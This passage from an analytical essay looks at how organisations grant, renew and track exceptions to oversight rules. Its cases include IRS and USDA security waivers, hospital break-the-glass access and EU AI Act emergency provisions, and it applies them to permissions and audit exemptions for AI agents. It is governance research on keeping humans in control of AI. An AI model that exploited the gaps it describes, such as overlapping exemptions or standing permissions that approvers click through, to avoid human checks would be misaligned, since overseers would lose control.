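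At CISA and in coding tools, the person who benefited from the permission had a lot of power over whether it was granted. CISA's acting director asked people who worked for him for permission, and developers grant standing permissions to their own agents.

### Owners and narrow permissions

US federal agencies name an owner for many of the weaknesses in their computer security. *Evaluation of Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&Ms) Process* (2026), by the Agriculture Department's inspector general (USDA OIG), describes the process. When an assessment finds a weakness, staff write a remediation plan that names the people responsible, rates the risk, estimates the cost and sets a completion date. Managers can also accept the risk, for example because the department still needs an old system with known weaknesses. They must then use a form to document their reasons and say whether a compensating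 control is in place.

According to CPA Practice Advisor (2014), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, allowed security exceptions when a requirement was not technically or operationally possible, or when it was not cost-effective. The cost-effectiveness test can be interpreted loosely because the cost of a safeguard is fairly certain but the loss it prevents is a guess.

The IRS's remediation plans show that an owner also needs time. *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved and Effectively Managed* (2023), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found more than 500 late plans. Of these, 23 concerned critical or high risks, including four weaknesses that staff had first identified in 2017. The team overseeing the plans had shrunk from 16 people in 2016 to eight, who had about 1,800 active plans between them. They told the auditors they could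 manage only basic oversight.

Some parts of the IRS did much better than others. In its research and statistics unit, 88% of active plans were late. The unit had no procedure of its own for handling them, and it had the equivalent of one and a half employees to solve the technical problems. In another group, which had recently hired two people and written a procedure, 30% were late. The groups' systems may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive. But after the auditors' first interview, the research unit sent in evidence to close 25 plans, so some of those had probably been delayed by a lack of attention rather than a lack of money.

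The IRS had finished dealing with 79% of the 12,089 plans it had created since 2005, so the system has some use. But *IRS Security Lapses Could Put Tax Data At Risk, TIGTA Says* (Farrell, 2025) reports that the inspector general found missed deadlines again two years after the audit.

A narrow scope makes an owner's job possible. The owner can foresee what a coding agent will do with permission to format files, but not with permission to run any command. But narrow permissions can add up to a broad one. Mulloy's six waivers of the launch constraint each covered a single shuttle flight, and together they covered every flight between the constraint and Challenger's last launch. Narrow exceptions also produce more paperwork, which is a problem for a team like the IRS's.

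### What an expiry date does to the total

Suppose a company grants 20 new exceptions to its AI oversight rules every month. If none expires and nobody ends any, 480 are open after two years, and the total keeps rising.

Now suppose each exception lapses after 90 days, or about three months. The total settles at 20 × 3 = 60. If staff renew a share *r* of exceptions each time they expire, there will eventually be 60 in their first term, 60*r* in their second, 60*r*² in their third and so on, for a total of 60 / (1 − *r*).

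| Share renewed each time | Open after two years | Open in the long run | Decisions due each month | Average life of an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 20 | 3 months |
| Half | About 120 | 120 | 40 | 6 months |
| Nine in ten | About 340 | 600 | 200 | 30 months |

With a 90% renewal rate, a "90-day" exception lasts two and a half years on average. Expiry dates still help the company, because the number of active exceptions levels off at 600, while without them it would pass 600 after 30 months and keep growing. However, reviewers would eventually face 200 renewal requests a month, or about ten every working day, and approve 180 of them, much like a developer clicking through permission prompts.

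A company that reports only that all its exceptions have expiry dates omits the more important figure, the number it renews.

Agencies have weakened expiry dates in several ways, including by letting staff move them. TIGTA examined 401 of the IRS's plans, and 74% lacked a required status update, a required comment on the due date or enough documentation to justify changing it. The auditors chose these plans by judgement, so the percentage may not hold for the rest. The IRS had already promised to review its accepted risks at suitable intervals and confirm that accepting them was still right, according to TIGTA's *Information Technology Risks Are Identified, Assessed, and Reported* (2019).

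An agency can also extend many approvals at once. Federal computer systems need official approval to operate, and in April 2015 the Office of Personnel Management had several approvals that had expired or soon would. According to Federal News Network, its chief information officer extended them and put off all new reviews because the agency was modernising its systems and would have to review them again anyway. The inspector general warned of extreme risk. The officer's reasoning was plausible, but it meant the end of the exception depended on a large computer project finishing on time.

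An approval can also expire without anyone acting on it. HSToday reports that parts of the Department of Homeland Security were running 79 unclassified systems on expired approvals in fiscal year 2016.

Airlines' deadlines are stronger because missing one grounds the aircraft. Software could enforce some AI deadlines even more reliably. If CISA had set its network to block ChatGPT again on a fixed date, nobody would have had to remember to restore the block or confront the director.

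### Substitute safeguards

A compensating control is useful if it catches roughly what the missing check would have caught. The nurse who asks for a patient's name and date of birth before scanning a loose wristband meets that standard. The officers who quickly looked up a face recognition match probably didn't meet it, because the rules called for two trained examiners.

People can also go on relying on a substitute that they have already found wanting, as NASA did with the second O-ring.

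Often there are no substitute measures. Agriculture Department officials blamed slow repairs on a lack of resources, but the department's inspector general found that the chief information officer's office had set up no alternative measures to use until the resources arrived.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that agencies consider letting applicants earn a waiver by showing that they will achieve the rule's purpose in another way. The advice concerns rules that agencies impose on others, but it would suit internal rules too. For example, a hospital that wanted to drop the second reader of its AI-read scans could first test the proposed substitute on old scans with known tumours and count how many it missed.

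### Acting first and asking afterwards

Some exceptions replace a check in advance with a review afterwards. Hospitals use them for patient records because a doctor in an emergency may need a file they can't normally open. With "break-the-glass" access, the doctor sees a warning, gives a reason and gets the file at once. Someone is then supposed to check whether the reason was good.

*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, examines access to genetic reports at a large hospital in Porto. Portuguese law allows only certain specialists to see genetic information. Until May 2009, the hospital's software let other staff open the reports anyway. It then began warning them about the law and the possible consequences, and asking for a reason. Over the next 44 months, unauthorised staff abandoned 45% of their 5,608 attempts.

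That figure may overstate the effect. In 93% of the abandoned attempts, the user closed the browser instead of pressing the decline button, and the researchers wonder whether some users mistook the warning for an error and started again. Completed accesses by unauthorised staff rose from about 47 a month to 70, although the hospital had far more genetic reports by then.

The later review is the weak part of these schemes. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined logs from a hospital whose staff used such exceptions heavily. They concluded that the log was too big, and the recorded reasons too uninformative, for anyone to feasibly audit it for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian research finding that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records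 by authorising themselves.

Asking for a reason does not guarantee a useful one. In Porto, one of the three heaviest users chose "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" for all 131 accesses. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that staff gave no reason for 37.7% of the drug alerts they overrode. They rarely typed a reason in their own words, and 68% of the typed reasons were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

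A quick response seems to work much better than a large log. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports on 444 employees of an American medical centre who had opened patients' records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them, chosen at random, that night to say it had noticed. During the seven-month study, 2% of them did it again, compared with 40% of those who got no email. These employees had no work-related reason to open the files, let alone an emergency. A doctor with a real need would presumably open the next file despite an email, and a hospital should want that.

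The EU AI Act applies the same idea to police. Where the Act lets them use live face recognition in public places, *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* requires them to first get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an urgent case, they may start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. The European Commission's *Recital 35* adds that they should limit urgent use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not ask earlier.

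Deletion removes much of the benefit of going ahead without a good reason. But the 24-hour limit applies to the request, not the judge's decision, and deleting a match does not undo an arrest police made in the meantime.

The EU AI Act's *Article 46* covers high-risk AI systems more broadly. Normally a provider must show through a conformity assessment that a system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. A national regulator may authorise a particular system earlier for exceptional reasons, such as protecting lives or key infrastructure. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the provider finishes the assessment. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities may again start using a system before requesting authorisation, but they must request it "without undue delay", with no limit in hours. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and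 discard all the results.

Under Article 46, the regulator may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, which include human oversight. The exception therefore postpones the formal proof of compliance, but the duty to comply still applies. A federal waiver in the United States, by contrast, can remove the safeguard.

There is little experience with Article 46. It has formally applied since August 2026, but the European Union postponed the main high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is hardly anything yet to make an exception from. Article 5's rules on live face recognition have applied since February 2025.

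### Registers and overlapping exemptions

A register lets people other than the owner notice a problem. Customs and Border Protection's January and July inventories were both public, so reporters could see that the agency had deleted its safeguard entries for a traveller identity system.

But a register is less useful when its entries are incomplete. Staff at the Agriculture Department left completion dates and milestones out of the official tracking system, so nobody could tell which repairs were late. Publishing a register is also risky, because attackers can use a list of unrepaired weaknesses. The department's inspector general withheld parts of its own report for a similar reason. An unpublished register that an outside auditor can read is a reasonable compromise for security exceptions, though it would not have helped the reporters.

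A register that lists exceptions one rule at a time also doesn't show how they combine. Suppose a company has two checks on an AI agent's actions, a person's approval beforehand and an audit afterwards, and excuses 10% of actions from each. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 would escape both checks if the two exemptions were independent, but 1,000 would if they covered the same actions. The register would show two 10% exemptions in either case.

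Exemptions probably coincide more often than they would by chance, because the same pressures produce them. A manager who excuses an urgent job from approval may excuse it from the audit too, and a senior person may be exempt from both. A single decision or tool can also remove several checks at once. When a federal agency finds that an AI system is not high-impact, all seven required practices stop applying, and in New Orleans a single phone app bypassed the sworn request, the examiners and the log. A register of exemptions arranged by system or by person would reveal such overlaps, and the company could then forbid anyone to skip both approval and audit on the same action.

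### Outside approvers and people who can refuse

An approver from outside the organisation doesn't lose money by refusing a request. This is the best argument for the FAA's role in approving airlines' lists and for the independent authority that investigators recommended to NASA after the Columbia accident.

Outside reviewers can still miss things, such as the alarm test that the FAA's master list lacked before the Spanair accident. Outside review also works only if someone examines the case. Under Article 46, the regulator must tell the European Commission and the other member states about each authorisation, which counts as justified if none of them objects within 15 days. The regulator does not have to share sensitive operational data about police work, so the other countries may have the least information in some of the cases that most need outside review.

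The right to refuse matters when someone is about to act on an exception. Thiokol's managers gave up that right the night before the Challenger launch, and Spanair's captain chose not to use it.

These cases understate how often the right to refuse works, because they are failures that became famous, while a sensible refusal usually leads only to a delay. They do suggest that the right is weak when the person who holds it also bears the consequences of refusing. An organisation could reduce those consequences by protecting people from penalties for refusing and by requiring anyone who overrules them to give written reasons.

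### Making it safe to admit an exception

None of these features works on an exception that people hide, so an organisation also needs staff to tell it about the exceptions they make. Britain's NCSC wants employees to be able to discuss security problems openly, and Anthropic lets its staff report violations of its safety policy anonymously. There is little evidence yet on how much more people disclose as a result.

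The hospital studies suggest that fear is only part of the problem. Nurses told managers about barcode workarounds and committees discussed them, but many of the workarounds continued. People who report a flat battery three times and never get a new one will probably stop reporting it, even if nobody threatens them.

A promise not to punish people who disclose workarounds also needs limits. The medical centre in the email study took no disciplinary action during the trial but disciplined all the offenders afterwards, which seems fair for people who had opened medical files for no work-related reason. Disciplining a nurse who scanned a spare barcode because the wristband was unreadable would be unfair. A workable rule might protect people who disclose workarounds they used to do their jobs, but not those who used them for private purposes.

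### The price of a waiver

Requiring more of people who want a waiver may lead them to find easier ways to avoid the rule. Federal agencies made 110 findings that a presumed high-impact use was not high-impact, but reported only a handful of waivers, which require far more work. Karnofsky similarly argued that Anthropic's old policy put pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Ferreira and colleagues warn that security measures that are hard to use push people towards less secure systems. If this is right, a strict waiver procedure can leave an organisation with few recorded waivers and less control than before.

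One argument against easy waivers is that they become routine. The Norwegian hospital staff needed only to authorise themselves, and did so for about half the records. Rostad and Edsberg found that the staff used the exceptions too often for them to count as exceptions. In Claude Code, writing a standing permission for commands takes seconds, and almost half of the active command-line users had written one.

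Both effects are probably real, but none of these studies made waivers harder to get and then counted all the other ways people got around the rule. The Porto hospital study came closest. Users abandoned many attempts to open a report after seeing the hospital's warning, but the researchers did not count how many of those users then asked an authorised colleague to open it.

An organisation can make a first, short exception easy to get and each extension harder, as the FAA does, or let people act at once and answer for it within a day, as Article 5 does. It can also make other ways around the safeguards harder to use. If federal officials had to write the same risk assessment to reclassify a presumed high-impact system as to waive its safeguards, reclassifying it would save them much less work. Some harmless systems would then need an assessment too, which is a real drawback, but a limited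 one if the requirement covers only the uses on the presumed list.

Hidden workarounds will always take less effort than filling out a form, since they require no paperwork. To reduce them, managers have to make the normal check easier, for instance by replacing the scanner's battery.

### When to change the rule

ACUS advises agencies to consider revising a regulation once they have approved a large number of similar waivers. It also refers to earlier advice to treat poor compliance as a sign that a rule may need amending. That advice would cover workarounds people use without applying for a waiver.

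The Porto hospital had both signs. Only 9% of the attempts to open genetic reports came from authorised staff. When unauthorised users gave a reason in their own words, about half said they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. The researchers ask whether the law fits the way hospitals work, and whether the authorised group needs updating. A doctor who orders a test will normally need to read the result, so if the law allows it, the hospital could add these doctors to the group and lose little protection. The remaining exceptions would be more suspicious and few enough to review.

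NASA also had a run of similar waivers, but a new rule that allowed some O-ring damage would only have made the drift official. The number of exceptions can show that the rule and the work no longer match, but not which of them is wrong. To find out, the organisation has to check whether the exceptions allow the danger that the rule was meant to prevent. In Porto, the danger was that people with no part in a patient's care would read the genetic report, and the doctor who ordered it is not such a person. At NASA, the danger was hot gas reaching the seals, and this was still happening, so NASA needed to keep the rule and change the joint.

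A limit on renewals would force this decision. In the illustration with 20 new exceptions a month and a 90% renewal rate, allowing at most three renewals would cut the long-run total from 600 to about 206. Each month, about 13 exceptions would reach the limit while staff still wanted to keep them. The company could sort these by reason and decide for each group whether to rewrite the rule, fix whatever makes it hard to follow, or stop the activity. Someone other than the exception holders should decide, since the holders would nearly always prefer to rewrite the rule.
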